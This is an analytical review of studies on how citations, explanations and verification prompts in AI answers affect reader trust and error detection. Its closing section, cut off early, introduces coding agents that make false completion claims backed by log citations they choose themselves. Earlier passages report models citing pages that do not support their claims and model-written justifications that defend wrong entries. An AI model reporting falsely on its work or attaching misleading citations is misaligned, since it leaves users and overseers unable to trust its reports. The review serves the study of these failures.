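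Interviews suggest that citations could make readers check less. Seymour and colleagues watched students at King's College London use Copilot to research the health effects of a cooking ingredient and to plan a day out. The students knew that AI systems can invent things, and many said they would check an answer before acting on it if the consequences were serious. Citations eased their worries, especially when the answer seemed plausible. One student said they wouldn't look at the cited website because they already had the information they needed and didn't want to spend more time on it.

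Another participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged one of the links reliable because of its address and its connection with the UK's National Health Service. The interviewer then asked what the website was about. It offered training in talking to people in distress, and "Sage and Thyme" was a mnemonic. The participant still thought the listed drawbacks sounded logical, but began to wonder whether they were true. Without the interviewer's question, the participant would probably have accepted the link as good evidence.

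The study has no comparison group, so it can't show what these people would have done with the same answers but no links. Without links, the participant who didn't want to spend more time might not have done a search either. The researchers point out that students may also be unusually ready to trust citations, since the academic papers they read have taught them to expect accurate ones.

Warren and colleagues ran a randomised comparison, but they varied explanations, not citations. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict and its certainty, and 83% of them opened all the evidence. Others also saw a written explanation that quoted or summarised the evidence, and only 55 to 57% of them opened all of it. So adding supporting text to an AI's verdict can cause people to look at less of the evidence. A citation might have a similar effect, but an explanation can partly replace reading the documents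 because it tells the reader some of what they contain, while a bare link can only suggest that the evidence exists.

The drop in checking did not clearly lead to more mistakes. Participants accepted the AI's wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32% with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Perhaps the explanations contained enough detail for people to spot the errors, or the second document rarely added much. Either way, the number of documents people open is an unreliable measure of how many errors they catch.

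Studies of web traffic can't settle the question either. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) describes a paper by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen in which Google's AI summaries cut clicks to publishers by 40%. This is the effect of the whole summary, which may reduce clicks simply by answering the reader's question. To isolate the effect of citations, researchers would have to compare the same summaries with and without links.

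To compare how much people check answers with and without citations, a study has to measure something both groups can do. One option is to record whether people search for the answer themselves, which they can do whether or not it has links, just as a programmer can rerun the tests whether or not an agent's report cites a log. But these searches are not always independent of the AI's sources. Many of the Copilot users said they would check its answers with a search engine, often the same one they believed it had used to produce them, and they might well have found the same pages.

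Counting the mistakes people catch avoids this problem. Researchers would plant known mistakes in some answers, randomly add or remove the citations, and let participants search the web freely before deciding whether to accept each answer. If people with citations caught fewer mistakes and also did fewer searches, less checking would be a likely reason they missed more. The experiment would need to be large, because few people check anything. If each person judged one answer, the experiment would need about 1,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 7% in the share who search.

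## Whether an unopened citation is a good reason to believe

It can be reasonable to trust an answer a little more because of a link you never open. Readers of history books treat footnotes the same way, and few have time to look up more than one or two. Whether the habit makes sense for AI answers depends on how the links were added.

### The case for trusting it

The argument for giving an unopened citation some weight has three steps:

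1. A citation shows any reader where to look, so it makes a false claim easier to expose.
2. Exposure costs an author something, such as a public correction or a damaged reputation. Authors who could face that cost attach citations to false claims less often than to true ones.
3. A claim with a citation is therefore more likely to be true than one without, and a reader can reasonably believe it more without opening the source.

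Readers of a journal article can rely on a citation they haven't opened because other readers might check it. Suppose 1% of readers check any given reference. If 1,000 people read the article, the chance that at least one of them checks it is above 99.99% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). A chatbot usually writes an answer for one person, so the chance that anyone checks is 1%. The company behind the chatbot may still lose customers if users and auditors keep finding bad citations, which gives it a reason to improve the system, but any one bad citation puts the company at very little risk.

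An unopened citation is also a better reason to believe a claim when finding the source took effort. A human author who looks for a source to back a false claim will often discover that the claim is false. An AI search tool can find a page on the right topic within seconds, whether or not the claim is true.

Even if nobody would catch a bad citation, links can be a sign that the system looked something up. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC News reports. On questions about US and Canadian news, the models were right 89 to 97% of the time with web search and 51 to 61% without it. A reader who can't tell whether a chatbot searched the web therefore has a good reason to prefer an answer with links, at least on recent news.

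This argument doesn't help a reader who uses a tool that always searches. It also fails if the links come from a separate search after the model has written its answer, as they did in the experiment by Ding and colleagues.

### Systems that cite everything

The second step assumes that authors are less likely to cite a source when their claim is false. But an AI system may cite sources simply because its developers told it to. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how AI search tools credit sources, uses an instruction written to resemble those in commercial products. It includes the words "Cite every factual sentence". The real products may have different instructions, and Suzgun and colleagues could find quotable default instructions for only two of the five leading systems they tested.

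A model can follow an instruction to cite sources without having good evidence. Onweller and colleagues required their models to cite sources in a set format, and GPT-5.4 produced a cited report for every question, even though the cited pages supported its factual claims less than half the time.

Training can have the same effect. In the study by Miroyan and colleagues, voters favoured answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with more supporting ones. If a company trained a model on votes like these, the model would learn to add links whether or not they supported the answer. If the company instead paid people to open the links and mark down the bad ones, false citations would again count against the model. So the objection applies only to some ways of building a system, and readers usually don't know how theirs was built.

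### What Bayes' rule implies

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, can make the disagreement more precise:

P(correct | cited) = P(cited | correct) × P(correct) / [P(cited | correct) × P(correct) + P(cited | wrong) × P(wrong)]

Here P(correct | cited) is the probability that an answer with a citation is correct, and P(cited | wrong) is the share of wrong answers that have a citation.

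Suppose an AI tool answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 of them right. It attaches citations to 90% of its correct answers (720) and 60% of its wrong ones (120). Of the 840 answers with citations, 720 are correct, so seeing a citation should raise a reader's confidence in an answer from 80% to about 86%. The other 160 answers are half right and half wrong, so a missing citation should change the reader's confidence much more, lowering it from 80% to 50%.

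Now suppose the tool attaches citations to 95% of its correct answers (760) and 95% of its wrong ones (190). Of the 950 answers with citations, 760 are correct, which is still 80%. The presence of a citation is therefore no reason to believe the answer, though the link may be useful to someone who wants to read more.

The result depends on the ratio of the two citation rates. In the first case, the ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the odds of a correct answer from 4:1 to 6:1. In the second, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio could also be below 1. If a model answers easy questions from memory and searches only when it is unsure, its cited answers could be wrong more often than its uncited ones.

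A favourable ratio also can't make up for very unreliable answers. Suzgun and colleagues asked some of the chatbots questions containing a false detail about a real news event, and GPT-5 answered only 19% of them correctly. If citations on those answers had a ratio of 1.5, a cited answer would still have a 26% chance of being correct.

### How often AI systems cite right and wrong answers

To use the formula, a reader needs to know how often a system cites sources when it is right and how often when it is wrong. Most studies report only the overall rate, but this is enough to set limits on how informative a citation can be.

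In the test of news questions, GPT-5 answered 85.0% correctly and gave at least one link in 97.8% of its answers. The share of its linked answers that were correct was therefore between 84.7%, if every answer without a link was correct, and 86.9%, if every one was wrong (0.850/0.978). So a link should have raised a reader's belief in a GPT-5 answer by at most about two percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro gave links in only 84.7% of its answers and was right 93.7% of the time, so between 93% and 100% of its linked answers were correct.

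Suzgun and colleagues told all the models to cite their sources and published the outputs, so anyone could count the links on right and wrong answers separately. They compared the six models and found no significant relationship between how often a model gave links and how often it was right (rank correlation 0.31, p = 0.54). With only six models, the correlation would have to be very strong to reach significance. The comparison also doesn't show whether a given model cites sources more often when it is right, which even a less accurate model could do.

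*Sources of Truth* (2026) reports how often AI products cited sources when answering mental health questions in seven languages. Out of 380 answers each, 1 had no citations from Perplexity, an AI search engine, compared with 27 from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and 55 from ChatGPT. If each product was right 80% of the time, a citation could raise a reader's belief to at most 80.2% for Perplexity, 86% for Google and 94% for ChatGPT. These limits assume that every answer without a citation was wrong, so the true figures are probably lower.

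Google's AI Overviews don't seem to omit citations at random. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got AI Overviews for 3,481 of them. Overviews had no citations for 6.4% of low-risk questions, compared with 17.6% of high-risk ones, such as those about possible emergencies. The questions whose Overviews lacked citations also tended to be longer. If Google's answers to risky questions are less accurate, its cited answers will be more accurate on average than its uncited ones. But people who ask about an emergency already know their question is risky, so a citation helps them only if it gives them further evidence about the answer they got.

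Suzgun and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages. The chatbots gave links in about 86% of their answers to Hindi questions and 94% of those to English, French and Turkish ones. They were also less accurate in Hindi, at 79%, than in the other languages, at 89 to 91%. The researchers suspect that both rates fall when a search doesn't find enough relevant material. If this also happens for individual questions within a language, a missing link is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

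### What auditors have counted as failures

Several audits of AI answers and their sources define failure in very different ways. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) describes a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

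*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a public service that answers questions about the European Union, ahead of Iceland's referendum on resuming membership talks. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed its answers and marked the cited sources they thought were unfit.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | How often it happened |
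|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (four search engines, 2023) | A sentence that its citations don't fully support | 48.5% of sentences |
| Liu and colleagues (same answers) | A citation that doesn't support its sentence | 25.5% of citations |
| Columbia Journalism Review (eight search tools, 2025) | Failing to identify the source of an excerpt correctly | Most tests, according to Einarsson and colleagues |
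| Suzgun and colleagues (six chatbots, 2026) | A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, whatever its citations | 11.9% of answers |
| Einarsson and colleagues (one public service, 2026) | An answer citing at least one source that a reviewer judged untrustworthy or irrelevant | 35% of reviewed web-search answers |
| Agnoli and colleagues (Google's AI Overviews, 2026) | A cited statement that the cited pages don't support | About 43% of cited statements |

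The tools got steadily better at some things, but the 12% in the news study and the 43% in the health study measure different faults, so the table does not show a trend over time.

Liu and colleagues measured *citation precision*, the share of citations that support their sentence, and *citation recall*, the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites two pages that together fully support it, the second cites a page that doesn't support it, and the third has no citation. Precision is 67%, because two of the three citations are good, and recall is 33%, because only one of the three sentences has full support. They wanted support for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", so some of the unsupported sentences in their audit may have been harmless.

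The search engines that Liu and colleagues tested in early 2023 are long out of date, but another of their findings still matters for the argument about being caught. Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (r = −0.96). A correlation this strong presumably compares averages for the four search engines rather than individual answers, and with four data points it would be only just significant (p = 0.04). Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied more text from their sources. Copied text nearly always matches the cited page, but it may not answer the question. Users who choose a search engine because it seems helpful may therefore favor one with worse citations, which is the opposite of what the second step requires.

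#### Support and accuracy

Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its cited pages supported it. Language models can give correct information that isn't on the pages they cite, and the pages themselves can be wrong or leave out what a doctor would consider important. One overview advised a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

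Measurement errors could also have hidden a real relationship. One AI model judged whether the pages supported each statement, and agreed with human reviewers on 81 of 100 statements. Another graded the accuracy of each overview against criteria written by doctors. Errors by either model would weaken any correlation between support and accuracy. But if the finding is right, even readers who knew that a link supported an overview's claims would have little reason to think the overview was more accurate.

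Wrong answers can also link to sources that support them. Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 errors, and in about a third of them the chatbot had used a relevant source that gave different details from the BBC report. For example, the report in Hindi said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but English-language sources gave 10 to 12%, so a reader who opened one of them would find the chatbot's figure there. Chatbots can cite sources for errors like this as easily as for correct answers, which pushes the ratio in Bayes' rule towards 1. Only 3% of the errors came from misreading the correct source.

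#### Citing less often

A citation is more informative if a system declines to answer when it can't find good evidence. The Tow Center researchers found that the eight search tools were generally bad at declining and guessed instead. They also found invented links and links to copies of articles on other sites. A link to a copy is a fault if the task is to credit the original publisher, but it may still let a reader check the claim.

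The Icelandic study compared a system that searched the web with one that used only an archive of articles written by experts. The web version answered the question in 91.5% of the reviews and the archive version in 48.5%, mostly because the archive version responded that it didn't have enough information. Such selectiveness should make a cited answer more trustworthy, but among answers that addressed the question, reviewers rated 89% of the archive answers and 85% of the web answers as factually accurate, which is not a significant difference. The two versions answered different sets of questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the selectiveness helped.

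Of the 110 web sources the reviewers objected to, they considered 87 untrustworthy and 23 irrelevant. Answers that cited these sources were not significantly less likely than the other web answers to read well or stay on topic, so a reader would have had trouble spotting them from the text alone. Reviewers did judge fewer of them ready to publish with minor edits (47%, compared with 81%), but they could see the sources when they decided, so the difference may just reflect their dislike of the sources.

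Onweller and colleagues found that the companies whose models cited the most had lower rates of factual support. GPT-5 Mini made the most citations, 1,272, and the cited pages supported its claims only 39% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of support, at 77%. The researchers suggest that models that cite selectively may make fewer mistakes. But GPT-5 Mini is also a smaller model, and companies train their models differently, so this comparison can't show that citing less improves accuracy.

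### Other explanations for the extra trust

Citations raised trust slightly in the experiments, which we would expect if readers were reasoning as described above. But the increase could also have several psychological explanations in which readers don't treat citations as evidence.

Ding and colleagues' idea that to trust is to stop monitoring comes from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which discusses what it means to rely on another person's goodwill. The idea predicts that readers who trust an answer will check it less, but it doesn't explain why a citation would raise trust. To explain that, Ding and colleagues suggest that being able to check an answer makes it seem more trustworthy, even to readers who never check it. If they are right, a broken link should raise trust as much as a working one until someone clicks on it.

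In *Influence*, the psychologist Robert Cialdini argues that people look to what others do when they decide how to act, which he calls social proof. Ding and colleagues treat each citation as an endorsement by an outside source. The simplest version of social proof theory predicts that five citations will raise trust more than one. The theory fits citations only loosely, though, because a website that discusses the same subject hasn't endorsed the chatbot's answer.

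In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz describe an experiment in which someone asked to skip ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason, and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. The reason "because I have to make copies" gave no real information, but 93% still agreed. When the person had twenty pages, this empty reason had no effect.

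Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested a similar idea in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They divided 30 people into three groups and had them use a system that recommended food. Empty explanations of the recommendations led to about as much trust as real ones, although a study this small could easily miss a difference. If the idea also applies to citations, irrelevant links should raise trust as much as good ones, but perhaps only when little is at stake.

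In *Nonprobative Photographs (or Words) Inflate Truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) found that people were more likely to believe a claim if it came with a related photo, even when the photo was no evidence for it. For example, a photo of macadamia nuts accompanied the claim that they are in the same evolutionary family as peaches. The photo may make the subject easier to imagine, and people may mistake that ease for a sign of truth. A link with a relevant title or a familiar website name could have the same effect. Ding and colleagues showed their participants bare numbers in brackets, which should have a much weaker effect because they give readers very little to imagine.

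### How to tell the explanations apart

The clearest test would be to tell half of the participants that a program adds links to every answer after the chatbot has written it. In that group, the extra trust should disappear if readers treat citations as evidence, but most of it should remain if they are responding to an empty reason or a feeling of familiarity. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral tested this.

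A second test would mix answers with and without citations from the same chatbot. In the first example above, a missing citation lowers the chance that an answer is correct from 80% to 50%, so a reader who reasons well should trust uncited answers less once they know the chatbot sometimes cites sources. In both experiments, however, each participant saw citations on every answer or on none.

This design makes it harder to call the participants irrational. Those who saw links saw them on every answer, so they had no uncited answers from the same chatbot to compare. They could reasonably conclude that the chatbot was searching the web, and chatbots that search are much better at questions about recent news. That conclusion was wrong in Ding and colleagues' experiment only because the researchers had added the links themselves.

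The size of the effect also doesn't show whether the added trust is justified. Ding and colleagues found an increase of about 0.4 points on a slider from 1 to 10. The slider isn't a probability scale, but if it were, the increase would be between four and five percentage points, slightly less than the increase from 80 to 86% in the first example.

Some of Ding and colleagues' other results bear on particular explanations:

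- Five citations raised trust about as much as one, which counts against the simplest version of social proof. But each participant saw the same number of citations throughout, so those who saw five had no answers with one citation to compare them with.
- Random links led to less trust than valid ones, which is weak evidence against the idea that any citation will do.
- People who trusted an answer less checked its citations more. This fits Baier's idea, but it is also what a sensible reader would do.

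Trust didn't drop significantly after participants had checked a random link, which is harder to reconcile with good reasoning. A link to an unrelated page is evidence that the chatbot attaches links carelessly, so a reader who finds one should trust its next few answers less. But participants rarely checked links, and some may have known enough about the subject to judge the later answers for themselves. The result is a reason to suspect that readers ignore bad evidence, but it doesn't show that they do.

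Readers may also be carrying over a habit of trusting unopened citations from academic papers, where it is sensible because authors have reputations to protect and other researchers look up references. If the students in Seymour and colleagues' Copilot study were doing this, their behaviour would look the same as a response to an empty reason. Telling them that the chatbot cites a source for everything would distinguish the two explanations, because only students who had been treating citations as evidence would have a reason to change their minds.

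## When shown evidence helps readers reject wrong answers

A citation that raises trust slightly could still do readers more good than harm if it helps them catch mistakes. To test this, researchers have to record how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

### Appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A simple measure of it is the gap between two acceptance rates:

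gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

The invented figures below show how three displays of evidence might change these rates. The last column counts right answers rejected and wrong answers accepted, out of 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Mistakes per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 34 |
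| Display A | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 28 |
| Display B | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 24 |
| Display C | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 40 |

Display A makes readers more willing to accept any answer, and display C makes them more suspicious of every answer. Only display B helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Display A still leads to fewer mistakes overall than showing no evidence, because most of the answers are right, but readers accept more of the wrong ones.

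An experiment needs both right and wrong answers to distinguish displays A, B and C. Readers accept 40% of the wrong answers with either B or C, so wrong answers alone can't separate those two, and right answers alone can't separate A from B.

### Links to pages that contradict the answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both acceptance rates. They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. With each question, participants saw a response from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The response gave the answer alone or added a one-paragraph explanation, three links, or both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web and didn't tell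 them whether Theta was right.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The gap starts out negative because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They took them from books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so participants' hunches tended to agree with Theta when it was wrong.

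Without an explanation, links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17. They raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points, which was not significant on its own. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.002), so the links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Most chatbots explain their answers, so the comparison closest to everyday use is between explanations with links and explanations without them. In that comparison, links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only about 6 points, with an interval from about zero to 12. Even with links, participants got only slightly more than half of the questions right, which is close to chance.

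Kim and colleagues' experiment includes many invalid citations, though it wasn't designed to study them. They examined the linked pages and found that all were real and relevant, and that they tended to be accurate. But an accurate page about populations can't support the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Most of the links on Theta's wrong answers therefore probably led to relevant pages that didn't support the claim, a kind of invalid citation that neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral deliberately tested. Adding these links made people *less* likely to accept the answer.

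The participants' ratings moved in the opposite direction. When asked whether Theta's response gave a good justification for its answer, they rated wrong answers 2.8 out of 7 without links and 3.9 with them. From ratings alone, the researchers might have concluded that the links made wrong answers more convincing. Justification ratings don't quite measure trust, but the result is a good reason not to infer reliance from the ratings in the earlier experiments.

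### What opening the links contributed

Participants opened at least one link in 26% of the responses that had links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. They rejected 37% of wrong answers when they had opened a link, 24% when they had left the links unopened, and 19.5% when there were no links. A little under half of the improvement over responses without links therefore came from responses whose links the participant hadn't opened.

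It isn't obvious how an unopened link could help anyone reject a wrong answer. Warren and colleagues, whose fact-checking study put the evidence on the same page as the AI's verdict, suggest that the benefit in Kim and colleagues' experiment may have come more from the linked sites' credibility than from their content. But a credible site should make a wrong answer more believable. The difference between 24% and 19.5% is small enough that it could be due to chance. People who were already sure of the right answer may also have had little reason to open a link.

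Selection could also explain part of the difference between 37% and 24%, because people who open links may be more careful in general. Other results suggest that at least some participants noticed contradictions. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links increased the average time per question by half a minute, compared with about 11 seconds when it was right. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it.

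People who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Finding a contradiction may have taken more work than they were willing to do. In the correct version of the Brazil answer, two links led to pages about Brazil and one to a page about South America's population. If the wrong version had similar links, a participant would have needed to find a number on each of two pages and divide one by the other to check the answer.

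Some contradictions are much easier to spot. In a smaller study in the same paper, 16 people answered questions using ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources and noticed the mistake.

Three of the twelve explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered "yes" but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, so about half of the continent's people live in Brazil. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a self-contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, though, so people may have found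 those three answers harder to believe even without the contradictions.

### Full text, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence in a task that consisted only of checking answers. They showed 162 US adults tables of facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each table had five entries, such as the study's location and main finding, and participants marked each entry as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the entries were wrong. The researchers had asked a language model for plausible mistakes, such as replacing Scotland with Alberta.

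A button beside each entry opened the evidence, which differed between three groups of 54 people:

- One group got the full article as a PDF.
- Another got the three paragraphs that shared the most important words with the entry, selected by a standard search formula.
- The remaining group got an explanation written by a language model, without the article.

Irons and colleagues report how often each group was accurate and how often it accepted an entry. If exactly 30% of the entries were wrong, these two figures are enough to work out the acceptance rates for right entries (R) and wrong ones (W):

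accuracy = 0.7R + 0.3(1 − W)

acceptance = 0.7R + 0.3W

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives accuracy − acceptance = 0.3(1 − 2W). The group with explanations was 80.8% accurate and accepted 86.5% of entries, so W is about 60%. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation and are approximate.

| Evidence | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Right entries accepted | Wrong entries accepted |
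|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

People shown explanations caught about 40% of the errors, compared with 74% for those shown the full article and 81% for those shown passages. The explanation group was just as confident in its judgements as the other groups.

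People worked faster with the passages than with the full article, but they were no better at telling right entries from wrong ones. In both cases, the rejection rate was about 65 points higher for wrong entries than for right ones. People with passages rejected more of both, perhaps because three paragraphs sometimes left out the fact they needed and they took its absence as a sign of error.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), because people with explanations accepted nearly every right entry, which made up for many of the errors they missed. At the same acceptance rates, explanations would lead to fewer mistakes than the full article if fewer than about 18% of entries were wrong. The article is still the better choice for a reader who cares mainly about catching errors, since a missed error may do far more harm than an unnecessary second look.

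#### Why the explanations hid errors

Much of the damage probably came from how the researchers produced the explanations. They gave the model the article and an entry and told it to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the entry was wrong. The model sometimes wrote that the entry was incorrect, and the researchers kept those explanations. But they had told participants that a *different* AI would check each entry and explain whether the entry was correct. Participants thought they were reading an independent check when they were often reading an argument written to defend the entry, so their mistake in believing it was understandable.

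Participants also couldn't see the article, so they had nothing to compare the explanation with. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants could open the evidence documents whether or not they got an explanation, and explanations had no clear effect on how often they accepted wrong verdicts. The two studies differ in other ways, but this contrast suggests that an explanation does less harm when readers can easily open the source.

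Irons and colleagues offer a more general reason, based on earlier research on automation. A tool that recommends a decision encourages users to stop thinking about it, whereas one that gathers information leaves the decision to them. Their results fit this idea. For short facts such as a location, the kind of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, which take more effort to check, people shown explanations accepted far more entries than the other groups and were less accurate than people shown the full article.

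Participants who saw explanations trusted them no more than other groups trusted the article or the passages. But they rated their trust in the AI that had filled in the table higher, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group with the article and 4.3 in the group with passages. The extra trust seems to have gone to the answer rather than the evidence, so asking people whether they trust a citation could miss this effect.

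Every group in the experiment was given evidence, so the results can't show whether any of these displays is better than none. The researchers also left out articles for which a participant had hardly opened the evidence. The results therefore describe people who looked at the evidence, which most readers of AI answers don't do.

### Displays that name evidence or prompt a check

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026), by Warren, Eser and colleagues, tested displays that gave readers nothing to open or inspect. Each of 5,151 US adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about gardening, physics or a blood pressure drug. Half of the versions were wrong, with errors such as advice to water a snake plant every day or a starting dose of the drug that was five times too high. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer, some gave the chatbot's confidence as a label or percentage, some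 combined source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed, and some had none of these.

Participants were poor at spotting the errors, rating the accuracy of right answers 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong answers 3.63. Showing high rather than low confidence raised ratings by the same amount (from 3.62 to 3.77), although the researchers had assigned confidence levels without regard to whether the answer was right. The researchers found no significant evidence that the effect of these displays depended on correctness. This resembles displays A and C in the invented table, which move acceptance of right and wrong answers together. Li and Aral's colour-coding also lowered trust, but they didn't compare its effects on right and wrong answers.

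Trust was significantly higher with source icons alone than with confidence percentages, but not significantly higher than with no indicator. This doesn't contradict the small increases that Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral found. The numbers in the statistical tests imply that only about 520 people saw source icons alone and about 520 saw no indicator. A comparison of groups that size would usually fail to detect an effect as small as Li and Aral's, and could easily fail to detect one as large as Ding and colleagues' once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

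All the displays stopped affecting trust once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right. The difference in trust between right and wrong answers then grew from less than a tenth of a standard deviation to nearly two standard deviations. Participants cared a lot about accuracy but could not judge it from the screenshot.

Prompting people to check may help more, if they follow the prompt. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask an AI health assistant a question and gave them false answers, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. They randomly assigned participants to see no verification feature, an icon warning that the answer might be wrong, an optional verification button, or a verification button they had to click before continuing.

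According to a Penn State news article by McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, the warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of participants verified the information when given the option, and those who did were less likely to accept the false claims.

People who chose to click may have doubted the answer already. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry doesn't report results for that group separately. The assistant also never gave a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether verification made people better at recognising errors or just more suspicious of medical advice in general, good or bad.

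Warnings may not lead to much checking. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an example at once to estimate the effect of each. Cues encouraging people to verify an AI search answer did not make them more likely to do so, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. The second result is some of the more direct evidence that a citation can discourage checking, at least when it names a source people respect. People didn't necessarily accept more wrong answers, though, since a credible source may also be a sign of a better answer.

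### Which features of a display matter

The displays in these experiments differ in whether readers can see the evidence without clicking, whether they can see a contradiction in it, and whether the system wrote that evidence.

| Display | Visible without a click | Contradiction can be seen | Written by the system | Result for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links (Kim and colleagues) | No | Often, on the linked pages | No | 68% accepted, compared with 78% for the answer alone |
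| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | In 3 of 12 cases | Yes | 83% accepted, compared with 78% for the answer alone |
| Full article (Irons and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | About 26% accepted |
| Passages (Irons and colleagues) | No | Often | No, but the system chose them | About 19% accepted |
| Explanation (Irons and colleagues) | No | Sometimes | Yes | About 60% accepted |
| Source icons (Warren and colleagues, screenshots) | No, and readers couldn't open them | No | No | No separate result for wrong answers |

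The percentages are not comparable between experiments because Kim and colleagues chose questions that mislead people, while Irons and colleagues asked people to compare a table with an article that determined the correct answer.

There is fairly good evidence that visible contradictions help people reject wrong answers. People rejected more wrong answers when they had links to accurate pages, more still when they had opened one, and most of all in the experiment where they had read an article or passages that often conflicted with the entry. Self-contradictory explanations had a similar effect. Only the addition of links was randomized, so the other comparisons are weaker evidence, but the effect was in the same direction in all of them. It would also be surprising if visible contradictions made no difference.

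It is harder to say whether it matters who wrote the evidence. In both experiments that compared a system's explanations with outside material, people accepted more wrong answers with the explanations, but the explanations also argued for the answer and the outside material didn't. An explanation that presented the evidence on both sides might do much better. Warren and colleagues' fact-checking study tested something close to this, explanations of uncertainty. People accepted wrong verdicts slightly less often with these explanations, but the difference could be due to chance. The results support the narrower conclusion that text arguing for a wrong answer makes people more likely to accept that answer when they can't easily see the source.

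It remains a conjecture that evidence should be visible without a click, because none of these experiments showed the same outside evidence openly to one group and behind a link to another. People opened the documents in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking study far more often than they opened Kim and colleagues' links, but the tasks were very different. In the interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, people liked designs that showed an excerpt from the source because it would save them effort. It may well do so, but the system could also choose an excerpt that agrees with its answer.

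An experimenter could use Irons and colleagues' materials to separate the effects of these features. Everyone would see the same paragraph about a wrong entry, labeled as an extract from the article for half of them and as an AI summary for the other half, and only some versions would include the contradicting fact. To test the effect of the click, the experimenter could show the paragraph openly to some people and put it behind a button for others. The experiment would also need correct entries, to check that people weren't just rejecting more of everything.

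## False completion claims and the log citations attached to them

In the experiment on checking tables against articles, the AI system had no influence on what the articles said. But when a programmer reviews an agent's report, the agent has decided which commands to run, written the report and chosen which lines of output to cite.

### How an agent makes a log citation

In the loop that OpenAI describes, the model writes a command, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the output to the model's prompt. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another command. The software records the output, but the model writes the whole message, including the citations.

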